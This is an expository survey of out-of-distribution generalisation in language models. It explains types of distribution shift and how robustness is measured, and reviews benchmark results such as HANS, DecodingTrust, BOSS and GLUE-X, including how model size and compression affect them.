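# Out-of-distribution generalisation in language models and the effects of model size and compression

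## What "out of distribution" means for a language model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a model's ability to perform its task well on inputs from a different source than its training data. Language models often lack this ability, and a high score on a standard test can hide the problem. A well-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained it further on MNLI, a large public collection of sentence pairs. BERT reached 84.1% accuracy on MNLI's own test pairs. They then tested it on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where the first sentence does not imply the second. BERT labelled every such pair as an implication, so its accuracy was 0%,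 compared with 50% for random guessing.

The training data explain much of this. MNLI's training set holds 2,158 pairs in which the second sentence reuses only words from the first and the answer is "implied", against 261 such pairs with the opposite answer. A model that learns "same words, therefore implied" loses almost no accuracy in training, or on MNLI's test pairs, because they come from the same source. Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. HANS, the test set that McCoy and his co-authors built, consists of sentence pairs that test whether a model is relying on the shortcut or doing the task.

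BERT had gone through two rounds of training by then. In pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of examples from one task, here MNLI. Larger models can often do without fine-tuning. Instead, the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and a prompt without any examples is called "zero-shot".

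### Kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for the correct output. A source of data is then a probability distribution over pairs, and it splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) gives how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) gives the correct output for each input, so it describes the task. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the general problem as finding the model with the smallest expected error under a test distribution P_test(x, y), given samples from a training distribution P_train(x, y). A low average error on enough training data is a good guide to the error in use when the two distributions are equal, but it may be a bad one when they differ. Yu and colleagues add that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. A claim that a model is "robust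 to OOD inputs" therefore means little unless the type and size of the shift are specified.

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classified 619 experiments from 449 papers, partly by which of p(x) and p(y | x) changes. In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. HANS is an example because the rules of English are the same as in MNLI and only the mix of sentence pairs differs. Most of the experiments they reviewed test covariate shift.

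The correct label for the same words can also change. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara, so p(y | x) differs between the two sets of reviews. Hupkes and colleagues call this label shift, and other researchers call it concept shift. A model cannot resolve it from the words alone, so developers either retrain the model or add the missing context to the input ("this is a review of mascara"), which turns the problem back into covariate shift. Both p(x) and p(y | x) can change at once, as when a model is given text in a new language. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to inputs for which training offered no correct label, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

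New combinations of known parts are a special case of covariate shift. For example, a model that has learned to carry out "walk", "jump" and "walk twice" might then receive "jump twice", which combines familiar words in a new way but follows the same rule. Handling such combinations correctly is usually called compositional generalisation. Researchers test it mostly on artificial data, where they can guarantee that a given combination never occurred in training.

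### Out of which distribution?

The formulas do not specify which of a language model's several data sources to treat as the training distribution, so an input is OOD only relative to a stated reference distribution. It is OOD if it comes from a different source than the reference and in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source. Four references matter in practice, namely the fine-tuning set, the examples in the prompt, the calibration set and the pretraining corpus.

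The fine-tuning set is the easiest to work with. MNLI, for example, is public, so anyone can count how often word overlap and implication occur together in it. But Yu and colleagues point out that a model may already have seen part of the test data, or something very like it, during pretraining. A drop in score then reflects how far the test data is from the fine-tuning set and pretraining corpus combined. One remedy is to train the model from scratch on the fine-tuning set alone. This gives a clean comparison, but it is expensive, and for a large language model it removes the pretraining whose effects are being studied.

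Examples in a prompt can also serve as the reference. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested whether the models could classify film reviews rewritten in biblical English as positive or negative. GPT-3.5 scored 64.95% when the prompt included eight examples in ordinary English and 71.29% when the eight examples were in biblical English. The weights were the same, so the gain came from the match between prompt and question. GPT-4 gained much less, from 83.22% to 84.63%. Some studies use an even narrower reference. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) labels a prompt with a 128-word book passage OOD because the study's standard prompts used passages of 10 to 64 words. That definition is legitimate, but it doesn't depend on whether 128-word passages were rare in training, and they surely were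 not.

Only compression involves a calibration set, a small sample of text that many compression methods run through the model to decide which weights to remove or how coarsely to round them. Computer code, for example, may be common in the pretraining corpus but absent from the calibration set.

For large prompted models, "OOD" is usually defined relative to the pretraining corpus. Outsiders can check this reference point least often, because the corpora are enormous and many developers do not release them. Hupkes and colleagues had to create a category, "assumed shift", for experiments in which researchers assume without checking that the training and test data differ. The share of such experiments grew over the five years before their review, and they were concentrated in tests that run a pretrained model directly on new data.

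In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral on product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart and on medical diagnosis cases. They explicitly assumed that both sets were OOD. *DecodingTrust* also acknowledged that it used artificial styles because its team could not inspect the training data. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing model safety, then reused *DecodingTrust*'s 9,592 sentences and described the more heavily rewritten ones as further from the training distribution, treating a reasonable guess as a property of the dataset.

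A model can also look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the user's goals or the form of the interaction change (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Evidence can replace the assumption. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, estimated how much one of its image sets overlaps in meaning with the training data of open models. It found, at 95% confidence, that the overlap is at most 5% for at least nine in ten of those models. This estimate isn't possible for closed models, so the benchmark needs a separate, indirect argument for them.

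Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, controlled the training corpus instead. They pretrained a small model of 25 million weights on simple machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, so a typo is OOD for that model almost by construction. They then added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With errors in only 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.01%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.26% to 86.45%. Typos may not be OOD for these two models, since text from the web is full of them. For Llama, however, the misspelt questions were certainly shifted relative to the worked examples in the prompt, which the researchers left clean.

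### Neighbouring problems

Typos also show how hard it is to separate OOD generalisation from other kinds of robustness. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list OOD generalisation separately from adversarial attacks, noisy input and sensitivity to prompt wording, but concede that the categories overlap. They classify typos as noise and mention that attackers use them too.

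An adversarial input is crafted to make the model fail, whereas an OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data and may turn out to be easy. Yang and colleagues compared robustness to the two and found that methods designed to improve one gave limited help with the other. Scores on the two kinds of test were roughly unrelated for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, negatively related for the 13-billion version and positively related for Mixtral. Three models and about 400 OOD test items are too few to establish a pattern by size, but the results don't support using one kind of score as a substitute for the other. HANS is a borderline case, because its sentences were written to defeat a suspected shortcut, but without searching for inputs that would hurt any particular model.

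OOD detection is a separate task from generalisation, which requires the right answer to a shifted input. A detector only has to identify the shift, so that the system can decline to answer or ask for help. When a cat-and-dog classifier is shown a fox, neither label is correct, so detection is the best possible outcome. Suresh and colleagues built a detector from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An input gets a high score if its description uses unusual features or if the dictionary reconstructs it badly. In their small model, text with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features than clean text. The score can flag an input before the model starts to respond.

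Plain difficulty is harder to rule out, because a shifted test is often harder too. McCoy and colleagues checked this by giving part of HANS to people. Three linguists got 97% right, but crowd workers got 76%, compared with 92% in an earlier study of MNLI, so HANS is harder for humans too. However, the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "implied" (75%) or "not implied" (77%), while the models were nearly perfect when it was "implied" and mostly far below chance when it was "not implied". Difficulty alone would not produce such a large gap between the two cases.

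The researchers also retrained BERT with 30,000 HANS-like pairs added to MNLI. It then did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI (84.4%), which suggests that the gap came from the training data rather than from limits on what the model could represent. However, the added pairs followed the same sentence templates as the test. When the researchers left some templates out of the added training data, BERT handled some of them and scored 0% on others.

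### Hard cases

*DecodingTrust* tests sentiment classification on 872 sentences from film reviews, automatically rewritten in styles that include Shakespearean and biblical English. In zero-shot tests on the more heavily stylised of two biblical versions, accuracy fell from 88.65% to 63.07% for GPT-3.5 and from 94.38% to 83.14% for GPT-4. Relative to the original reviews, this is covariate shift if the rewriting preserved the sentiment, which it may not always have done. A tweet-style version, which the paper treats as closer to familiar text, already lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by almost eight points, and damage to the sentences could explain part of that drop. The OOD label is even less certain relative to the pretraining corpus, since Shakespeare and the Bible are widely available on the web. The corpus probably lacks film reviews written in those styles, which would make the rewritten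 reviews a new combination of known parts.

**A question about an event after the training cutoff** is guaranteed to involve a distribution shift, if the cutoff date is right. The wording may be ordinary, but the model lacks a fact that it cannot work out by generalising. If the question is old and the answer is new, such as who holds an office, p(y | x) has changed. Accuracy is a misleading score for these questions. On news questions from early 2023, GPT-4 got 20.15% right and GPT-3.5 got 44.49%, but GPT-4 declined to answer 73% of the questions and GPT-3.5 only 36%. On the questions they did answer, GPT-4 was slightly more accurate. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) repeats the design with questions from 6 August 2025 onwards and likewise treats a higher refusal rate as the desired result. It classes the test as OOD robustness, but the test is better described as measuring whether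 a model recognises missing knowledge.

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on additions of up to five digits and test it on twenty-digit ones. The rule for addition is the same but the inputs are new, so this is covariate shift relative to the fine-tuning set. Hupkes and colleagues describe such splits with a property τ of each example, here the number of digits, and a rule that assigns examples to training or test according to τ. Longer sums also offer more chances for error. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently, completes 95% of five-digit sums but only 82% of twenty-digit ones, even though its accuracy per digit is unchanged. Comparison with a second model trained on long sums shows how much of the drop is due to length itself. If the pretraining corpus is undisclosed, developers can only guess whether the model has seen twenty-digit sums before.

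A test can be harder than the training data without being out of distribution (OOD). Suppose a model is trained on a random half of an exam's question bank and tested on the hardest tenth of the rest. Under a strict reading of the formula, p(x) has changed, because the test over-represents hard questions. Hupkes and colleagues' τ can be almost anything, including how late in training a model learned an example. But the training half also contained hard questions of the same kind, so a low score shows that the model is poor at them, and the test is still in-distribution by source. If the developers had kept every hard question out of training, the same test would be OOD.

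## How robustness to a shift is measured

A model's score on a shifted test depends on both its general ability at the task and its robustness to the shift. Researchers use four measures to separate the two, and the same models can rank differently depending on the measure.

OOD accuracy is the share of shifted inputs that a model gets right. It is usually an average, which can hide a complete failure on one kind of input, so some of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues review focus on the worst-scoring group instead. The ID–OOD gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy on the same task. For compressed models, retention is the compressed model's score divided by the score of the dense model (the original, uncompressed model) on the same test.

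OOD accuracy and the gap can point in opposite directions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, next to a model that scores 90% and 76%. The 90% model is slightly better on shifted inputs, but it loses 14 points to the shift and the 80% model loses only 5. To compare models of unequal strength, Taori and his co-authors proposed a fourth measure, effective robustness:

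ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here f is the model, and β(x) is the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model with ID accuracy x. Researchers estimate β by running many ordinary models on both tests and fitting a trend line. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model below it does worse on shifted inputs than expected from its ID accuracy.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that dense models of various sizes follow the trend OOD = 1.2 × ID − 36, in per cent, and that one of them scores 90% ID and 72% OOD. Its developers prune it (remove some of its weights) in two different ways.

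| | ID | OOD | Gap | ID retention | OOD retention | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 90 | 72 | 18 | | | 0 |
| Pruned model A | 85 | 66 | 19 | 94.4% | 91.7% | 0 |
| Pruned model B | 85 | 62 | 23 | 94.4% | 86.1% | −4 |

Model A matches the trend, which predicts an OOD accuracy of 66% for any dense model with an ID accuracy of 85%. It therefore resembles a weaker dense model, and its loss is general. Its gap is wider than the original dense model's, and it retains less of its OOD score than of its ID score, which seem to suggest special damage on shifted inputs, but the trend accounts for both. Model B lost ten OOD points. Its lower ID accuracy predicts a loss of six, so the other four are an additional loss.

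A's gap widened because the line has a slope above 1, so each ID point lost comes with a loss of 1.2 OOD points. With a slope below 1, the same kind of general loss would narrow the gap, and pruning would seem to make the model more robust.

A four-point difference can also be noise. If the OOD test has 400 questions, the 95% margin of error around a score of 62% is almost five points either way. With 10,000 questions, it is about one point.

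### Why the trend is fitted on transformed accuracies

The straight line in the example can't hold everywhere, since it predicts an OOD accuracy of −6% for a model with an ID accuracy of 25%. Researchers therefore usually transform both accuracies before fitting. The logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that the step from 90% to 99% is slightly longer than the step from 50% to 90%. The fitted trend is then

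logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

where w is the slope and b the intercept. Converting β(x) back to an ordinary accuracy before the subtraction keeps effective robustness in percentage points. Another common choice is the probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which has a very similar shape.

Taori and his co-authors chose the logit because it gave the best fit. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) also offers a theoretical reason for a straight line on the probit scale. It uses a simplified setting with two classes, where the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud. The probit of a linear classifier's accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the decision boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. With many input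 dimensions, that direction is almost certainly close to parallel with the boundary, so the move has little effect on accuracy. The probit accuracy after the shift is therefore about α/γ times the probit accuracy before it, for every linear classifier. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82% and one with 80% to about 72%.

The argument assumes that the classifier is independent of the direction of the shift. Pretraining on data that includes shifted examples can violate that assumption and put a model above the line.

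### What the trends look like for images

Taori and his co-authors tested 204 classifiers trained for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. They fitted β to 78 models trained without any special effort to make them robust. All 78 scored lower on ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers built by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, but their ImageNet accuracy predicted the new score almost perfectly (r² = 1.00). Under natural shifts, most techniques designed to improve robustness left models on the line. Training on larger and more diverse data sometimes raised them slightly above it. In the best case on ImageNetV2, accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of 8.6.

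Miller and colleagues then trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and found similar lines for satellite images and several other kinds of data. The line for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a later reproduction of its test set had an r² of 0.997 across 1,060 models. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. On these shifts, a larger model did better on unfamiliar images only to the extent that it did better on familiar ones.

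A change to a model can produce positive effective robustness and still lower its OOD accuracy. In experiments by Taori and colleagues, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames. However, among models with the ResNet-50 architecture, this training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points. The paper therefore recommends also reporting relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy. For a pruned model, this is its OOD accuracy minus the dense model's, or −6 for model A.

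This caution matters for compression because random errors can push a model above the line, as Miller and colleagues point out for classifiers whose answers are mixed with random guesses. Suppose the test in the invented example has four options per question, and a third pruned model answers like the dense one except that it guesses on a random tenth of the questions. It scores 83.5% ID and 67.3% OOD. The trend predicts 64.2% OOD, so its effective robustness is +3.1 points. Its ID-OOD gap is also smaller than the dense model's, at 16.2 points instead of 18, and it retains slightly more of the dense model's OOD score than of its ID score. Only the 4.7-point fall in OOD accuracy shows that the model has become worse on shifted inputs.

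### When there is no single trend

For some shifts, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy too poorly to fit a useful line. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises.

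A straight line also fails to describe the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy when a test's creators select questions that one particular model gets wrong. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Weaker models scored close to chance on it, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Taori et al. describe a similar case in language. When the commonsense test Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%, but two months later BERT scored 86%. Even without such selection, the relationship varies across language tasks, and the BOSS benchmark shows three different ID–OOD patterns.

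Researchers should therefore check the fit before relying on the residuals, which normally takes labelled OOD data for many models. *Agreement-on-the-Line (2022)* avoids the need for these labels by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer on ID inputs and on OOD inputs. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow nearly the same one, so researchers can estimate the slope and intercept from unlabelled data. Yu and colleagues caution that neither pattern holds for every shift.

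### The choice of models and ID test

A line that fits one set of models well may not fit others. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on satellite images fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but those fine-tuned on wildlife photographs fell on a different line. Networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 had smaller gaps than the usual trend predicted.

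*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the ID test can change which models seem more robust. It compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the ID test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was held-out YFCC images. A model tends to score low on an ID test that does not match its training data, so the trend predicts a low OOD score, and the model's actual score is well above that prediction.

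Their repair is to use one ID test for each training source and fit a plane:

logit(β(x₁, x₂)) = w₁ · logit(x₁) + w₂ · logit(x₂) + b

Shi and co-authors also applied the measure to models trained on LAION, another set of captioned images. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the fit improved from r² = 0.216 with ImageNet alone to 0.982 with both in-distribution tests. The LAION models' average effective robustness over four out-of-distribution tests fell from 5.96 points to zero. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) had traced the high effective robustness of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, to its pretraining data, but most of that advantage disappears on the new measure. Some of it may be real, since a few LAION-trained models left out of the fit still scored 7.5 points above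 the plane on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8 with ImageNet alone.

### The missing ID test for large language models

This fix requires researchers to know what every model was trained on, which they don't for most large language models. Even when the corpus is public, the right in-distribution (ID) test is not obvious, because a held-out sample of web pages has no questions and answers to score. Researchers often treat a standard benchmark as ID instead.

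Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, argue that the distribution of prompts a language model should handle is usually not well defined and varies with the use. Weighting every benchmark question equally is therefore only one of many options. When they tried other weights on four benchmarks, scores changed by up to 10% and models moved up to five places in the rankings. An uncertain ID score also makes the predicted OOD score uncertain. With the trend from the worked example, a five-point change in ID accuracy changes the predicted OOD accuracy by six points, more than model B's additional loss.

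Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can distort the result in either direction. A model appears six points less robust if contamination raises its ID score by five points, while the same rise in its OOD score makes it appear five points more robust. Taori and his co-authors found an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R among models trained on extra data, but they could not tell how many artistic renditions the extra data contained. Test data can also influence a model when developers use them to choose its settings. DomainBed, an image benchmark described by Yu and colleagues, guards against this by selecting models on data from the training distribution.

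Comparing a dense model with its own pruned version avoids part of the problem, because both went through the same pretraining. But if pruning erased memorised answers to the ID test more than it harmed general skill, the drop in ID score would overstate the loss of skill, and the pruned model would look more robust than it is.

### The degree of the shift

Most OOD tests contain one fixed amount of shift, and a result at that amount may not carry over to another. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to images of handwritten digits in ten steps. They trained small networks on the clean images and the lightest noise, using more than 20 methods, and then picked the networks that did best at noise level 4. The networks picked from ordinary training scored 77.8% at level 4 but only 47.7% at level 5. The ranking of methods also changed.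 Networks trained with the CAD method scored higher than those trained with Mixup at level 4 (94.1% to 93.2%) but lower at level 6 (58.6% to 69.2%).

Robustness to a strong shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a mild one. Training on strongly rotated digits sometimes lowered accuracy on slightly rotated ones. On clean digits, classifiers built on CLIP matched networks trained from scratch, but at the lightest noise level one version fell more than 40 points behind. Li and colleagues suspect that such noise was rare in CLIP's pretraining data. On rotated digits, a more familiar kind of change, the CLIP classifiers were only slightly worse than the networks trained from scratch under mild shifts and much better under strong ones.

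They recommend testing at several degrees of shift wherever possible. All their experiments used images, but the design is easy to apply to text, for instance by adding typos to 5%, 10% and 20% of the words. Model B's four-point additional loss would be measured at just one of those levels, and could be smaller or larger at another.

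## Fine-tuned models tested on new datasets

Researchers usually test a fine-tuned language model on shifted text by using a different dataset for the same task. The fine-tuning dataset is the reference distribution. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran an early large comparison of this kind, with thirteen models and seven datasets, in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*.

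Four of the datasets contain reviews labelled by sentiment. SST-2 consists of snippets from professional film critics and IMDb contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers, so the researchers trained on each and tested on the other. They split Yelp's restaurant reviews by cuisine and Amazon's product reviews by category. In STS-B, a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. ReCoRD contains reading-comprehension questions about articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They also used telephone conversations, face-to-face conversations and letters from MNLI, the seventh dataset.

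The older models in the comparison had little or no pretraining. A bag-of-words model records which words occur but not their order. The others start from word2vec or GloVe, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. They average those lists or pass them through a small network, such as an LSTM, which reads the words one after another. The pretrained models were BERT in two sizes, DistilBERT (a smaller model distilled from BERT), ALBERT (a BERT variant that reuses weights across layers) and RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design as the large BERT but was pretrained on more text.

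Each cell below gives the ID score followed by the OOD score. STS-B scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Training data → OOD test | LSTM (word2vec) | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| STS-B, image → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
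| STS-B, headlines → news paraphrases | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| ReCoRD, CNN → Daily Mail | – | 53.2 → 46.7 | 67.2 → 59.8 | 71.5 → 72.2 |

The pretrained models lost far less than the LSTM, whose ratings became useless when it was tested on news paraphrases instead of headlines. But another older model, the bag-of-words model, lost only 7.6 points when tested on SST-2 instead of IMDb, while the LSTM lost 26.3.

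Some shifts barely reduced any model's performance. The same type of LSTM, trained on reviews of American restaurants, lost at most 1.6 points on reviews of Chinese, Italian or Japanese ones. BERT Base, trained on MNLI's telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On Amazon reviews, it did poorly only when the change was extreme, such as from baby clothing to music.

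### Size, distillation and pretraining data

BERT Large has about three times as many weights as BERT Base, but its ID–OOD gap was no smaller on any of the five shifts in the table. Larger versions of ALBERT did not reduce the gap either. From these gaps, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that larger models are not always more robust, in contrast to earlier results on images. BERT Large still had the higher OOD score on four of the five shifts, by 13 points on the Daily Mail questions, so it would usually be the better choice for unfamiliar text. On the other shift, from headlines to news paraphrases, it scored more than six points below BERT Base.

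They also found that distillation can reduce robustness, but their ReCoRD results don't seem to support this. DistilBERT retained less of BERT Base's score on Daily Mail questions than on CNN questions, whichever source it was trained on. After training on CNN articles, it retained 84.6% on CNN questions (ID) and 74.5% on Daily Mail questions (OOD). After training on Daily Mail articles, it retained 76.1% on Daily Mail questions (ID) and 84.7% on CNN questions (OOD). The Daily Mail questions are harder for every model except RoBERTa, so the additional loss seems to come from their difficulty and not from the shift.

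The other comparisons are mixed. When trained on MNLI's telephone conversations, DistilBERT retained 95.2% of BERT Base's score on telephone conversations and 91.9% on letters, a small additional loss. When trained on Yelp reviews of American restaurants, it matched or beat BERT Base on all three other cuisines.

More varied pretraining data seemed to help. RoBERTa had a smaller gap than BERT Large on every shift in the table, and one of the largest differences between the two models is the amount and variety of their pretraining text. No experiment changed the variety alone, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from variety. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the amount of text is an incomplete explanation, because GloVe's word lists come from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT's pretraining used about 3 billion.

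The same study tested OOD detection with sentiment classifiers trained on SST-2, treating low confidence as a sign of OOD text, such as newsgroup posts. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the OOD text, BERT Large wrongly flagged 30.5% of ordinary film reviews and the LSTM 92.2%, close to the 95% expected by chance. RoBERTa generalised best but was a worse detector than BERT Large, wrongly flagging 43.0% of the reviews.

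### Harder test sets

A model's performance can drop only slightly on a new dataset either because the model is robust or because the new dataset is too similar to the old one. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that the datasets are often too similar, because researchers had chosen OOD datasets for their popularity and many popular datasets resemble each other. They built the BOSS benchmark to provide clearer and harder shifts. It covers sentiment, toxic language, natural language inference, named entities (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text) and question answering.

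For each task, they collected existing datasets and chose a large and varied one as the ID dataset. They then looked for three OOD datasets whose text came from clearly different sources and was dissimilar in meaning, which they measured with a model that turns sentences into vectors. The shift also had to be challenging, meaning that a model fine-tuned on the ID dataset had to lose substantial accuracy on the OOD datasets.

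For sentiment, BOSS uses Amazon reviews as the in-distribution dataset. T5-large, a Google model with 738 million weights, scored 90.94% on Amazon reviews after being fine-tuned on them. It scored 92.69% on IMDb, so although IMDb's reviews come from a different website, they are useless here as a test of robustness. The same model scored 75.16% on SST, 49.90% on SemEval, which consists of tweets, and 47.38% on DynaSent, whose creators collected sentences that existing sentiment models got wrong. BOSS uses these three as its out-of-distribution datasets.

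This procedure guarantees large drops, so their size does not estimate the drop on a typical new dataset. Several of the OOD sets, including DynaSent, also contain examples that their creators wrote or selected to fool models. BOSS is better suited to comparing models and methods under difficult shifts. Kumar and Mishra still described it in 2025 as a notable attempt at a more challenging test suite.

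Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took the broader and less selective approach in *GLUE-X*. They kept the training data of GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and added 15 OOD test sets for eight of its tasks (13 according to the abstract of the version published in 2023). They fine-tuned 19 models and prompted two others, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned models lost 20.05% of their ID score on average. The best of them, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 on ID data to 74.62 on OOD data. Human annotators, who were given instructions and a few ID examples, fell from 87.10 to 80.14.

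The sentiment results support the criticism of easy distribution shifts. After training on SST-2, ELECTRA-large still averaged 94.67% on film, restaurant and product reviews from four sources. On the hardest task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, its correlation with the right answers was only 37.85 out of 100.

In *GLUE-X*, the way a model was pretrained mattered more than its size. ELECTRA-base scored 67.78 on the out-of-distribution sets, two points more than BERT-large, which has three times as many weights. T5 lost 18.57% of its in-distribution score with 61 million weights and 16.98% with 738 million. DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT-base, lost 22.78%, compared with 21.91% for BERT-base.

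### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Yuan and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with larger models that received a few ID examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned model was DeBERTa for named entities and T5 for the other tasks. The table shows some of the results for the two strongest prompted models, both from OpenAI.

| Task | Test set | Fine-tuned | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
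|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (ID) | 90.94 | 84.60 | 87.75 |
| | DynaSent | 47.38 | 74.88 | 77.18 |
| | SST | 75.16 | 77.23 | 75.07 |
| Inference | MNLI (ID) | 89.40 | 71.21 | 68.12 |
| | ANLI | 36.19 | 50.88 | 49.47 |
| | WANLI | 63.32 | 53.32 | 49.47 |
| Questions | SQuAD (ID) | 93.14 | 82.33 | 82.82 |
| | SearchQA | 37.47 | 69.55 | 64.10 |
| | NewsQA | 63.77 | 54.79 | 50.37 |
| Named entities | Few-NERD (ID) | 79.89 | 48.56 | 40.21 |
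| | CoNLL | 69.10 | 57.08 | 57.02 |

They concluded that developers with plenty of ID data should fine-tune a small model for ID inputs and prefer a large prompted model for OOD inputs. The published abstract repeats this advice. The results strongly support the advice on ID inputs, since the fine-tuned model beat both OpenAI models on the ID set of every task, but the advice on OOD inputs is too general. Across the 15 OOD sets, text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned model on nine, gpt-3.5-turbo on seven, and LLaMA-7B, Meta's much smaller model, on three. None of the three beat it on any OOD set for named entities.

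This comparison has two problems. The preprint's tables give two different scores (57.47 and 50.67) for the fine-tuned model on AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments that tests resistance to adversarial changes, so small differences on that set are weak evidence. The researchers also note that the prompted models may have seen some of the "OOD" datasets during pretraining.

Some of T5's drop of more than 43 points on DynaSent may come from different labelling rules. If the two datasets' annotators disagreed about when a review counts as neutral, for instance, even a model that labelled Amazon reviews perfectly would lose points on DynaSent. But gpt-3.5-turbo scored 77.18% on DynaSent when prompted with only a few Amazon reviews as examples, and 79.10% with examples from DynaSent itself. Different rules therefore seem unlikely to explain most of T5's drop, unless gpt-3.5-turbo had memorised the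 answers.

All these prompted models date from 2022 or 2023, and current ones are much stronger, so the results are weak evidence of how prompting and fine-tuning compare today.

### How OOD scores change as ID scores rise

Yuan and colleagues tested whether better ID performance leads to better OOD performance. They trained models to many levels of ID performance, for example by varying model size and training length, and found three main patterns.

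- The OOD score rises in a straight line with the ID score.
- The OOD score rises slowly at first. Beyond a turning point, a small gain in ID score brings a large gain in OOD score.
- The OOD score first falls as the ID score rises and then recovers, which gives a V shape. This happened mainly in natural language inference.

One pair of datasets fitted none of these patterns. As models trained on ordinary online comments got better at recognising the toxic ones, they got worse on the AdvCivil dataset.

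The usual measure of effective robustness relies on a single straight trend line, so it works only for the first pattern. When the trend is V-shaped, a model with 70% ID accuracy may have lower OOD accuracy than a weaker model for reasons that apply to every model at that stage.

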